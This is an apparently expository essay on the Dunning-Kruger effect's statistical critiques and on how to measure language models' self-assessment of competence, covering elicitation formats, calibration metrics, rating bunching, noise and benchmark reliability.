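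The method fails if luck in the first year affects confidence. A student who got lucky grades might then expect too much, which would hide some of the effect, so Feld and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. They also criticize Ehrlinger and colleagues for dividing a shared-score slope by the reliability, which they say would make the bias worse. It would if the slope were that of overestimation, bλ − 1, but Ehrlinger and colleagues describe dividing the slope of the estimates themselves, which is the right correction.

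The timing of the estimate also affects the artifact, which is smaller when researchers ask after the test, as Kruger and Dunning did. Students know nothing about their luck on an exam before they take it, but afterwards they may know that the questions suited their revision, though not which of their guesses were right. Feld and colleagues show that luck a student knows about raises the score and the estimate together, so it creates no false overestimate.

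Noisy scores are unlikely to produce the whole pattern, since b is roughly 0.4 on both the Maastricht exam and the psychology exam. Students in general adjust their predictions too little for their own ability, which is also what a cautious forecaster with poor evidence would do. But the instrumental-variable method fits one straight line to all students, so it cannot show that the weak ones had less insight than the strong ones.

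### When the skilled misjudge themselves more

In three studies, Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) gave people trivia quizzes, word games and similar tasks designed to seem easy or hard. One way they made a task seem hard was to demand very precise answers. After an easy task, people of all skill levels thought they had done well compared with others, so the poor performers were far too optimistic. After a hard task, everybody thought they had done badly, so the poor performers were about right and the best performers were much too modest.

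This is a problem for interpreting the original graph as a measure of insight, because by that standard skilled people lacked insight on the hard tasks. A simpler reading is that people of every skill level make about the same guess about their rank, and that the guess shifts up or down with the difficulty of the task. People whose actual rank is close to that guess look perceptive, so the poor performers on the hard quiz needed no self-knowledge to be accurate.

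Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that these were unfamiliar tasks at the extremes of difficulty. They noted that the tests in the 1999 paper were not easy either, with average scores of 49% to 66% on two of them, yet the bottom quarter still greatly overrated themselves. They also objected that the reversal concerns rank, which depends on what people believe about others, while the dual-burden account mainly concerns recognizing one's own errors. Their meta-analysis found that poor performers overrated their rank because they misjudged their own performance, and that mistakes about other people contributed little.

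The objection limits what the reversal can refute, because someone may overestimate their score on a hard quiz and still underestimate their rank, as Moore and Healy found. But the reversal still counts against the graph of percentiles, which remains the most famous evidence for the effect.

### Unequal scatter and curved lines

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs that regression and a general bias would not produce. They gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their intelligence relative to others by marking one of 25 columns, ordered from low to high. They then fitted a line predicting self-rated intelligence from measured intelligence and applied two tests.

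The Glejser test checks whether the points scatter more widely around the line at one end than at the other. If unskilled people have only a vague idea of their ability, self-ratings should vary more among people of equally low ability than among people of equally high ability. Deviations from the line should then shrink as intelligence rises. Gignac and Zajenkowski found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of −0.05.

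The other test was whether the line is curved. If unskilled people's self-ratings respond less to real differences in ability, the line should be flat at the low end and steeper at the high end. In the two-equation model, everybody has the same b, so the line is straight. A curved line did not fit their data better than a straight one, and they concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artifact.

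With 929 people, a correlation of −0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so a strong trend in scatter is unlikely. But people can have poor insight without their ratings being scattered, and the Glejser test would then miss it. The test measures how far ratings are from the fitted line, which is the average rating given by people of similar intelligence, not how far they are from the truth. If every unskilled person confidently gave the same wrong rating, all of those ratings would be close to the line and the test would not detect the error. Gignac himself questioned in 2022 whether the Glejser test is valid for this purpose.

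Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, raised a different objection, about how the self-ratings were converted to IQ scores. Gignac and Zajenkowski had turned the 25 columns into IQ scores of 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 160. Someone who marked column 20 therefore got a self-rated IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant roughly the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. As evidence, he notes that even the most intelligent people in this study seemed to overrate themselves, which is unusual.

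Under Hiller's coding, one column equals 1.5 IQ points in the middle of the scale and 7.5 at the ends. A line that is straight under one coding can be curved under the other, so the result of the curvature test depends on the coding, and the data don't show which coding is right. Hiller admits that he has not tested his assumption about what people meant, and suggests asking for percentiles directly. In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski replied that researchers in one study had already asked for percentiles, and that their curvature test largely failed to support the hypothesis there as well.

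### The Bayesian model

Asking people to estimate how many questions they answered correctly avoids this difficulty, since the estimate and the score are on the same scale. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths used such estimates in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021) to look for curvature in much larger samples. They recruited about 4,000 people online for each of two studies, which repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests with 20 five-option questions each.

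They compared two versions of a model in which people reason soundly from imperfect evidence:

1. A person starts with a belief about their own ability, θ. It takes the form of a bell curve whose center is high for optimists and low for pessimists.
2. The chance of solving a question of difficulty β is p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))), where g is the one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.
3. The person forms an impression of whether each answer was right, and the impression is wrong with probability ε. They therefore believe they were right with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).
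4. Bayes' rule combines these impressions with the starting belief, and the result becomes an estimated score.

If ε is 0, people know which answers they got right, and their estimates follow their scores fairly closely. If ε is 0.5, their impressions are no better than chance, and everyone's estimate stays at the starting belief. For values in between, estimates rise with scores, but more slowly than the scores do. A more optimistic starting belief raises all the estimates, which produces the familiar pattern of low scorers overestimating themselves by more than high scorers underestimate themselves.

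In the constant-error version, ε is the same for everyone. Low scorers still overestimate themselves most, partly because they have more errors to overlook. If two people each misjudge 40% of their answers on a 20-question test and count those that feel right, the one who got 5 right would count 9, and the one who got 15 right would count 11.

In the performance-dependent version, ε falls as the score rises:

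ε = ε₀ − α × (score / 20)

This expresses the dual-burden account in numbers. Low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer was right, so their estimates respond less to their results and the line bends upward. The table gives the best fits. The "typical miss" is the square root of the average squared difference between people's estimates and the model's predictions, calculated from the published totals.

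| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Chance of misjudging an answer, constant version | 40% | 45% |
| The same, performance-dependent version, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 45% to 35% | 50% to 35% |
| Typical miss, constant version | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| Typical miss, performance-dependent version | 3.74 | 3.94 |

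The performance-dependent version fit the data better in both studies, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion favored it by 29 points for grammar and 49 for logic, and a difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. A curved line also fit better than a straight one. But grouping the data into quarters, as the traditional graph does, made the two versions indistinguishable.

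Letting ε vary improved the fit only slightly, reducing the typical miss by 0.02 to 0.03 questions out of 20. The version with constant ε already produced most of the flatness, even though it gives low scorers no special deficit. The results suggest that everyone was poor at judging their answers and that low scorers were slightly worse.

Even that slight difference may not reflect a difference in insight. Jansen and colleagues used the same score to measure ability and to judge people's estimates of their own scores. Someone who guesses on all 20 questions will usually score between 2 and 6, so differences among the lowest scores are mostly luck, and people's estimates can't be expected to track them. This alone would flatten the line at the low end and could produce some of the curvature. Jansen and colleagues also note that a firmer starting belief has much the same effect as a larger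 ε, so low scorers may be no worse at spotting errors but slower to change their minds about themselves.

Sample size probably does not explain why Gignac and Zajenkowski found no curve. If the two studies had included only 929 people each, their statistics for curvature would be about 9 and 15, still above the usual threshold of about 4. The difference more likely comes from what people were asked. People estimating their score just after a grammar test draw on memories of particular questions, which they don't do when rating their intelligence in general.

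### Measuring insight answer by answer

In February 2022, McIntosh and Della Sala argued in *The Psychologist* that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a regression artifact and that a single overall estimate is a poor measure of insight. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that they had ignored research that answered these criticisms. He cited Feld and colleagues on double use of the score, Ehrlinger and colleagues on reliability, and Jansen and colleagues on insight. He also gave evidence that does not rely on ranking people by score: of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test. Only three of those 36 realized it at first, and 17 did after watching a video of themselves.

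The video result is the more informative of the two. If students had only lacked information about what they did, the video should have supplied it, but 19 of the 36 still thought they had passed. They may not have known what good resuscitation looks like, as the dual-burden account would predict. Dunning's other evidence, from Feld and colleagues and Ehrlinger and colleagues, is less specific. It shows that overestimation remains after the correction, but not that a lack of insight among the unskilled causes it. Like Gelman, Dunning also argued that the effect is real whatever produces it.

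McIntosh and Della Sala published a rejoinder, and that December their group's *Skill and self-knowledge* tested the cause directly on a reasoning task. It was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the design and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data. The 151 participants were current or former university students, most of them from Edinburgh. They solved visual puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a pattern. The first block of 48 puzzles measured their skill. In the second block of 90, they also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their rank and overall score.

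Skill in the first block correlated at −0.57 with errors about rank in the second, and at −0.43 with errors about score. The familiar pattern was therefore present in a split design. The confidence ratings made it possible to examine insight separately:

- Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, correlated at 0.66 with performance.
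- They were no worse at using the information they had. Metacognitive efficiency, which allows for the level of performance, correlated at −0.13 with performance and −0.12 with skill in the first block, and both ranges of error included zero.
- They were less confident than good performers. The weakest had an average confidence of about 2.3, the same as the strongest when they got a puzzle wrong.

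Someone who is guessing between two pieces has no information about which guesses are right. Poor performance can therefore explain poor sensitivity without a separate failure of self-knowledge.

McIntosh and colleagues next used path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that might produce it. For errors about rank, the route from skill through performance had a strength of −0.69, and the routes through insight and confidence added up to +0.15. The pattern is a negative correlation, so differences in insight and confidence slightly weakened it. They concluded that the data refute the dual-burden account.

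The evidence is less decisive for errors about score. In the full model, planned in advance, performance contributed −0.17 and the measures of insight and confidence −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. The result resembled the one for rank only after they dropped two of the routes. They also report that a statistical comparison overwhelmingly favored a model with performance alone, but that comparison is doubtful because the models contain different sets of variables, which changes the score used to compare them. Also, because the error is the estimate minus the performance, performance will appear to drive the error if estimates track it weakly for any reason.

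The study does show how a general bias shapes the graph. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 77.5 on average but thought they had scored 62.4, so good performers underestimated their scores by more than poor performers overestimated theirs. When the same people, with the same insight, estimated their rank, their average guess was the 58th percentile and the usual lopsided pattern appeared.

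### How the two results fit together

Jansen and colleagues found that low performers judge their answers less accurately, while McIntosh and colleagues say that low performers have no metacognitive deficit. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. The error rate ε is closest to metacognitive sensitivity, which was also lower among low performers in the matrix study. Jansen and colleagues did not measure efficiency, so they could not tell whether low performers used their information poorly or had less of it.

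The remaining disagreement is about causes. In the Bayesian model, a higher ε among low scorers adds only slightly to their overestimation. In the matrix study, it added nothing to errors about rank. These findings could both be right, because the tasks differ. Few people have firm false beliefs about abstract puzzles, but many have them about grammar.

Dunning gives an example from finance. Asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200, when the correct answer is £265. Others have no theory and know they are guessing. The first group's misconception produces both the wrong answer and the confidence in it. McIntosh and colleagues accept that such cases exist but regard them as exceptions. How common they are in ordinary work would have to be measured, because results from grammar quizzes and matrix puzzles can't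 establish it for other fields.

### Which designs could separate the explanations

Unskilled people overestimate themselves more than skilled people do, even after corrections for luck in their scores, but graphing the results by skill quartile does not show why. Studies have corrected for reliability, used a second measure of skill or offered cash prizes, and weak sensitivity to skill in everyone could still be enough to explain their results. Tests for scatter and curvature do address whether unskilled people have poorer insight into their own skill, but the results depend on the scale and on assumptions about what poor insight would look like.

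Experiments that change people's performance or knowledge can better show why poor performers look overconfident. McIntosh and Della Sala describe one from 2019 in which people pointed at dots on a touchscreen. The researchers first measured each person's accuracy, then gave inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The inaccurate people were still worse at judging which attempts had succeeded, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. In this task, then, they had looked overconfident because of their low hit rate rather than their poor insight.

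Pointing resembles golf, which Kruger and Dunning excluded from their claim. Their training experiment changed what people knew about logic, but it could not show how much of the original pattern was caused by a lack of knowledge. The dot experiment could be adapted to find out. If weaker students got grammar questions easy enough that everyone answered the same proportion correctly, lower scores could not explain any extra overestimation among the weaker students.

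## Asking a model how well it will do

A language model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it, so a tester can collect its forecast in one conversation and its attempt in another, and repeat both as often as needed. Psychologists cannot do this with people. But the forecast also depends on how the tester requests it, so some published differences between models, or between models and people, may come from differences in how the question was asked.

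### Formats

| Format | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number for one item | "How likely are you to solve this, from 0 to 100?" | Calibration and discrimination |
| Predicted total | "How many of these 20 will you get right?" | Overestimation on the whole set |
| Token probability | The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer | How strongly it favors that answer |
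| Comparison | "Which of these two are you more likely to solve?" | Discrimination |
| Decision | "Will you attempt this for $1 if failing costs you $1?" | Whether the estimate passes a threshold, mixed with attitude to risk |

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats explicit statements of confidence as a truer test of metacognition than token probabilities, because the model has to put its own uncertainty into words, rather than an outside observer inferring it.

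Researchers can check a model's item ratings against its predicted total, since the probabilities for the items should add up to that total. If a model gives 90% on each of 20 questions, the probabilities add up to 18 correct answers, so a predicted total of 14 is four too low to match.

The tester can also show the model two tasks and ask which one it is more likely to solve, so the model doesn't have to give a number. Among pairs where the model solves exactly one task, the fraction where it picked that task estimates the same quantity as AUROC. The tester should show each pair in both orders, in case the model favors whichever task comes first. These comparisons cannot detect overconfidence, because a model that will fail both tasks still has to pick one.

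A model's decision to attempt or decline a task is closer to what matters in practice. If success pays W and failure costs L, attempting is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above L / (W + L). The threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 75% when the model would gain $1 or lose $3. A tester can vary the stakes to narrow down the estimated chance of success behind the model's decisions.

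But decisions also reflect caution. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row at equal stakes, choosing tasks so that each model could solve about half. They asked each model whether it would accept the contract and how likely it was to succeed. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, the ideal rate, but its stated chances of success had fallen much less and were still too high. They attributed the difference to risk aversion. Someone who saw only the decisions might have concluded that the model had stopped overestimating itself.

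In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) used another behavioral measure alongside stated scores, namely whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. This measure has a similar weakness, since a model may change a correct answer because it tends to defer when questioned, not because it was unsure.

### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to predict their total score on a task, do the task and then estimate the score they had achieved. In one study they tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. In the others they answered 22 trivia questions or 30 questions about an unnamed university, each with two possible answers. Each study included between 110 and 164 people, and the researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the sketches and 100 times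 on the other tasks.

| Task | Who | Forecast | Score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
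| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini identified, on average, fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had identified 14. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the human participants appeared able to adjust their expectations after the task. Cash gives the example of someone who predicts a score of 18, gets 15 and then estimates 16.

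The results are more mixed than that. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved after both of the tasks it did. After the trivia questions, people's estimates moved further from their scores, falling below 11, the score expected from guessing. Everyone had also done a short practice round with feedback before forecasting, so the forecasts already drew on some experience of the task. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

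Cash and colleagues also compared the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. ChatGPT-4o's trivia forecasts missed by 3.4 questions on average, and people's missed by 3.5. But ChatGPT-4o's forecasts were too high by a fairly constant 3.3 questions, which a user could subtract. People's forecasts were right on average but varied widely from person to person. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a hundred runs of one chatbot are not like a hundred people, because the runs tend to give similar answers.

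Barkan and colleagues gave models software problems that needed many steps, and after each step asked them for the probability that they would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

### Hidden reasoning

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in their single-step experiments because a reasoning model can solve a short task before it gives its forecast. They list this choice as a significant limitation. People who use these models for difficult work usually leave reasoning on, and switching it off changes the model's success rate and keeps it from working through what a task involves before estimating. A test with reasoning off for both the forecast and the attempt can compare the two fairly, but its result may not apply to normal use. If reasoning is off only for the forecast, the model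 may not take into account that it will be able to reason during the attempt.

Long tasks partly avoid this problem because a model cannot solve a software task in its hidden reasoning if the solution depends on files it has not opened and tests it has not run. Barkan and colleagues therefore left reasoning on for some models in their multi-step experiment. Those models judged their chances no better than the others did. For short tasks, a tester could allow a small reasoning budget and, where the reasoning is visible, check how often it already contains an answer.

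### Separating the estimate from the answer

In many tests, a model gives an answer and a confidence rating in the same reply. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked for the two separately. In one prompt, they showed a model ten multiple-choice questions and asked it to estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. They asked for the answers in another prompt. The closest comparison is their quiz-like prompt, where the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

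The questions came from physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. Xu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Asking separately reduced the average error from 38.7 points to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B, and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. Accuracy hardly changed. (The published averages for Claude and GPT-4o seem to have been swapped, so these figures follow the results for each subject.)

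Much of the gain could come from the models lowering all their estimates. Claude's error on expert physics fell from 65 points to 17, but Llama's error on college biology, where it got 90% right, rose from 5 points to 17. Xu and colleagues note that their method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. But they also found that it made GPT-4o's estimates more sensitive to difficulty, which a uniform drop would not explain.

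In a further test, GPT-4o got 36% of a set of short factual questions right under both prompts. Its average estimate was 78% when it had just answered them and 25% when it had not, so a large overestimate became a smaller underestimate. (The reported calibration error of 6 points for the second case can't be right, because it cannot be smaller than the 11-point gap between the averages.)

The experiment's separate prompt changed two things at once. It removed the answers from the conversation, and it asked for the estimate in advance instead of afterwards. Cash and colleagues kept everything in one conversation and still found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave higher estimates after answering than before, so timing may matter more than separation. Asking for the forecast and then the answers in a single prompt would help distinguish the two effects.

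*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the questions in the opposite order. In its "knowledge boundary" test, a model first answers one of 453 expert-level questions. In a separate turn, it is shown the question again and asked whether it can answer it, yes or no. It gets credit for a yes if its answer was right and for a no if it was wrong. The separate turn is meant to keep the reasoning behind the first answer from influencing the judgment.

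Whether the procedure achieves this depends on whether the second question is asked in the same conversation as the first. Li and colleagues are inconsistent about this, calling the second question both a separate turn and a separate dialogue. If the first answer is still in the conversation, the model is judging an answer it can see, which is ordinary after-the-fact confidence. If the conversation is new, the model can't see its earlier answer, but it can still solve the problem again before replying. Li and colleagues ran reasoning models at medium effort where possible, which gives those models room to do so. Even a new conversation doesn't show whether the model is judging its own ability or just how hard the question looks.

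In the yes-or-no format, an honest "no" can be marked wrong, because a model that knows nothing about a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of guessing right. The score from always saying no also depends on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 30% of the questions right can score 70% this way, while one that gets 60% right would score only 40%.

### Personas

Xu and colleagues also asked models to play a person of a particular race, gender and age and estimate how many questions they could answer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B underestimated their scores with every persona. The size of the underestimate varied by persona, though their accuracy barely changed. For example, both models gave lower estimates when playing women. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for every group.

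One explanation is that the models estimated how well the character would do but answered the questions using their own knowledge. If so, we can learn little from the result about how well they judge themselves without a persona, but it shows that a role in the system prompt can change a model's estimate without changing its ability.

The paper's results for experts and laypeople are weaker evidence. The models gave high estimates for experts and low ones for laypeople, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as a bias because accuracy was similar in both roles. But the estimate prompt described a third person, "A", and asked how many questions A could answer. Predicting that an expert would answer more questions than a layperson is sensible. The accuracy figures came from the model itself playing each role, so they are not a fair standard for judging a prediction about A.

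### Round numbers

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

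Changing the scale did not fix this. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range. Even with random sampling at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output more varied, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the usual scale were multiples of five.

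When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out. This can make a model look less confident than it did on the usual 0-to-100 scale. A rating of 90 is 90% of the way up the usual scale but only 75% of the way from 60 to 100, so a model that always writes 90 would seem to have lost 15 points of confidence.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave the highest metacognitive efficiency for every model they tried. The gain over a scale from 0 to 100 was modest, between 0.03 and 0.08 on a measure where 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the available information. The meaning of this gain is uncertain because their formulas derive both the numerator and the denominator of the efficiency ratio from the confidence ratings, while the standard measure derives one of them from the answers.

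Bunching also distorts the statistics researchers calculate from the ratings. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 90 and gets them all right, then rates another 100 answers at 100 and gets 90 right. If a researcher puts all ratings from 90 to 100 in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the calibration error is zero. If the two ratings go into separate groups, each group is off by 10 points, so the calibration error is 10 points. Dai and Wang found a milder version of this in real data, where GPT-5.2's error on one test was 8.2 points when the groups covered equal ranges of confidence and 5.1 when they held equal numbers of answers.

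Answers with the same rating are tied, which limits how high AUROC can be. Gemini was about as accurate on the answers it rated 100 as it was overall. With so many answers tied at 100, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6 even if it ranked all its other answers perfectly. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of their figures for Gemini must be wrong. The bunching of ratings fits earlier findings, summarized by Xu and colleagues, that models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%.

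### Noise in the estimate and noise in the score

A model asked the same question ten times may give several different estimates. This noise in the self-assessment S has different effects from noise in the observed score X. Suppose a tester compares many models whose forecasts rise point for point with their competence and have no general bias. Competence has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, and the noise, whether in S or X, has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

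| | Noise only in forecasts (S) | Noise only in scores (X) |
|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between forecast and score | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Change in overestimate per extra point of score | 0 | −0.33 |
| Change in score per extra point of forecast | 0.67 | 1 |

As in the two-equation model, only noise in the scores produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern, while noise in the forecasts makes the most confident models look overconfident. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which kind of noise is present. (The table leaves out the limits of the scale.)

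Noise in forecasts is usually the cheaper kind to reduce, since asking for another number costs much less than another attempt at a long task. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance of their random noise to a tenth. But repeating one prompt does nothing about the effect of its wording, which shifts every reply in the same direction. With W wordings and n samples of each, the variance left in the average is

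σ_w² / W + σ_s² / (Wn)

where σ_w is the typical shift from one wording to another and σ_s is the spread between replies to the same wording. If σ_w is 6 points and σ_s is 8, twenty replies to one wording leave an error of about 6.3 points. Five replies to each of four wordings leave 3.5, for the same number of queries. Neither removes a bias that all the wordings share.

Averaging forecasts also changes what the test measures. Someone who asks a model once and acts on the reply gets all of the noise, so a test meant to inform that use should report how both single forecasts and the average perform.

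### An elicitation procedure

For an estimate made in advance, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Decide the conditions of the attempt, such as tools, time and reasoning budget, and describe them in the question. Otherwise the model has to guess what it is forecasting.
2. Ask for the forecast in a new conversation, without an answer or a persona. Run the attempt in another new conversation. If the model will have a particular system prompt in real use, include it in both.
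3. Write about four wordings before seeing any results, including one that asks for the chance of failure. Report the result for each, because an average could hide a conclusion that depends on one phrase.
4. Sample each wording several times, with the settings people will use in practice. At a temperature of zero the replies may all be identical, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.
5. Plot the ratings before calculating anything from them. Count how many distinct values appear, what share the top three account for, and how many replies are missing or out of range. If one value dominates, try a 0–20 scale or comparisons between pairs of tasks.

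To measure after-the-fact confidence, the tester replaces the second step by showing the model the finished answer in a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct. Asking again in the original conversation is also useful, because a model may rate an answer differently when the conversation shows that the answer is its own.

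## Measuring competence separately from self-assessment

Careful wording and repeated forecasts do nothing about luck in the scores, so a tester also has to measure competence well.

### Two sources of error in a score

A model's score can differ from its competence because the test happened to contain questions that suited it, or because it happened to give better answers than it usually would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of an average score on n questions as

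Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's chance of success on a question, so Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. E[σ²] reflects how much the model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly.

Adding questions reduces both kinds of error. Having the model answer each question K times divides E[σ²] by K but doesn't change Var(x). In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

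Psychologists can rarely use this remedy because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. His data include about 1,000 answers per model to each of 500 mathematics problems. When he compared pairs of models, the error from the choice of questions was less than half as large as the error from sampled answers. That ratio understates the error from the choice of questions when measuring one model's competence, because comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of that error.

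Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent. If a model always gives its favored answer to a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of success becomes a certainty and a 40% chance becomes zero. In his example this triples Var(x), and repeated attempts can no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also change the competence being measured. For example, if the chances of success are spread evenly from one-third to 1, average success rises from 67% to 75%.

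Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled Miller's standard error, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

### Twenty questions or five hundred

Suppose a model's true accuracy across programming languages has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It forecasts its accuracy in each language before seeing any questions, and every forecast is exactly right. A tester then gives it n questions per language, with one attempt at each:

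- Variance of true accuracy: 0.10² = 0.01
- Average error variance: E[T(1 − T)] / n = (0.70 − 0.50) / n = 0.20 / n

With 20 questions, the error variance is also 0.01, so half the variance in scores is luck and the reliability λ is 0.5. A shared-score analysis then gives a slope of −0.5, the same as Feld and colleagues give for a test whose scores are half luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest-scoring quarter of languages averages 52% against forecasts of 61%, and the highest-scoring quarter averages 88% against forecasts of 79%. With 500 questions, λ is about 0.96, the slope is about −0.04, and the 9-point gaps between forecast and score shrink to half a point.

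The table adds repeated attempts, on the assumption that two-thirds of the error comes from sampled answers, as in Miller's example.

| Questions per language | Attempts at each | Reliability (λ) | False slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

It is therefore better to make one attempt at each of 100 questions than five attempts at each of 20. That isn't always possible with long tasks. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one well-known example has fewer than 100.

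*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* used the same questions to rank languages and to judge confidence. It had 1,000 questions for each of 25 of its 37 languages, 118 for Ada and 90 for Ceylon. If accuracy varied across languages as it does in the example, the false slope would be about −0.02 with 1,000 questions and −0.18 with 90. Luck affected measured accuracy most in some of the rare languages where the paper reports the most overconfidence, but its effect was probably too small to explain much of the pattern, unless many of the questions were near-duplicates.

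Reliability also depends on how much true accuracy varies among the things being compared. If its standard deviation were 3 points instead of 10, as it might be among similar models, 500 questions would give a reliability of only 0.68.

### Confidence about the same questions

The forecasts in this example did not depend on which questions were drawn. More often, testers ask for confidence on each question and average the replies. The draw can then affect both average confidence and the score, since an unusually easy set of questions raises both.

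With 20 questions per language, a model that knew its exact chance of answering each question correctly would show a slope of −0.33 instead of −0.5. Its confidence would reflect the luck in which questions were drawn, but not the luck in whether it got them right. Confidence stated after the attempt can reflect some of both, which flattens the slope further. A tester therefore cannot calculate the artifact from the reliability alone and subtract it.

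### Removing the luck

In a split design, item-by-item confidence has to come from the second set of questions, as do the scores it is compared with. If it came from the ranking set, a language that happened to get easy questions there would have both a higher rank and higher confidence. The model would then look more overconfident in high-ranking languages than it is, which could hide a real Dunning–Kruger effect.

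Writing new questions is better than halving the 20-question test, because each half would have a reliability of one-third, and a real shortfall in sensitivity would appear only a third as large as it is. The design fails when luck on the two sets is correlated, for instance because both include questions about the same passage or code repository.

Researchers can also estimate a test's reliability by splitting it into halves. If scores on the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the whole test as 2r / (1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this formula to repeated trials measuring how much irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's success on each question. On average, the halves correlated at 0.73 for one benchmark and 0.50 for another, which gives reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67 for the full set of trials. *Are Benchmarks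 Reliable?* (2026) split 50 answers per question from one model into two halves and found a rank correlation between them of at least 0.85 on all six benchmarks. Both studies used the same questions in each half, so these figures don't measure how much results vary by chance with the choice of questions.

Repeated attempts alone are enough to measure competence when the forecast concerns one particular task, such as fixing a given bug. Competence is then the success rate over unlimited attempts at that task, so there is no error from sampling questions.

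A second test of the same skill can serve as an instrumental variable, as students' grade averages did for Feld and colleagues. The method is better justified for models than for students, because a model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier scores, so lucky scores cannot raise its confidence. It still fails if the second test measures a different skill, or if the same faulty grader or leaked source affects both tests.

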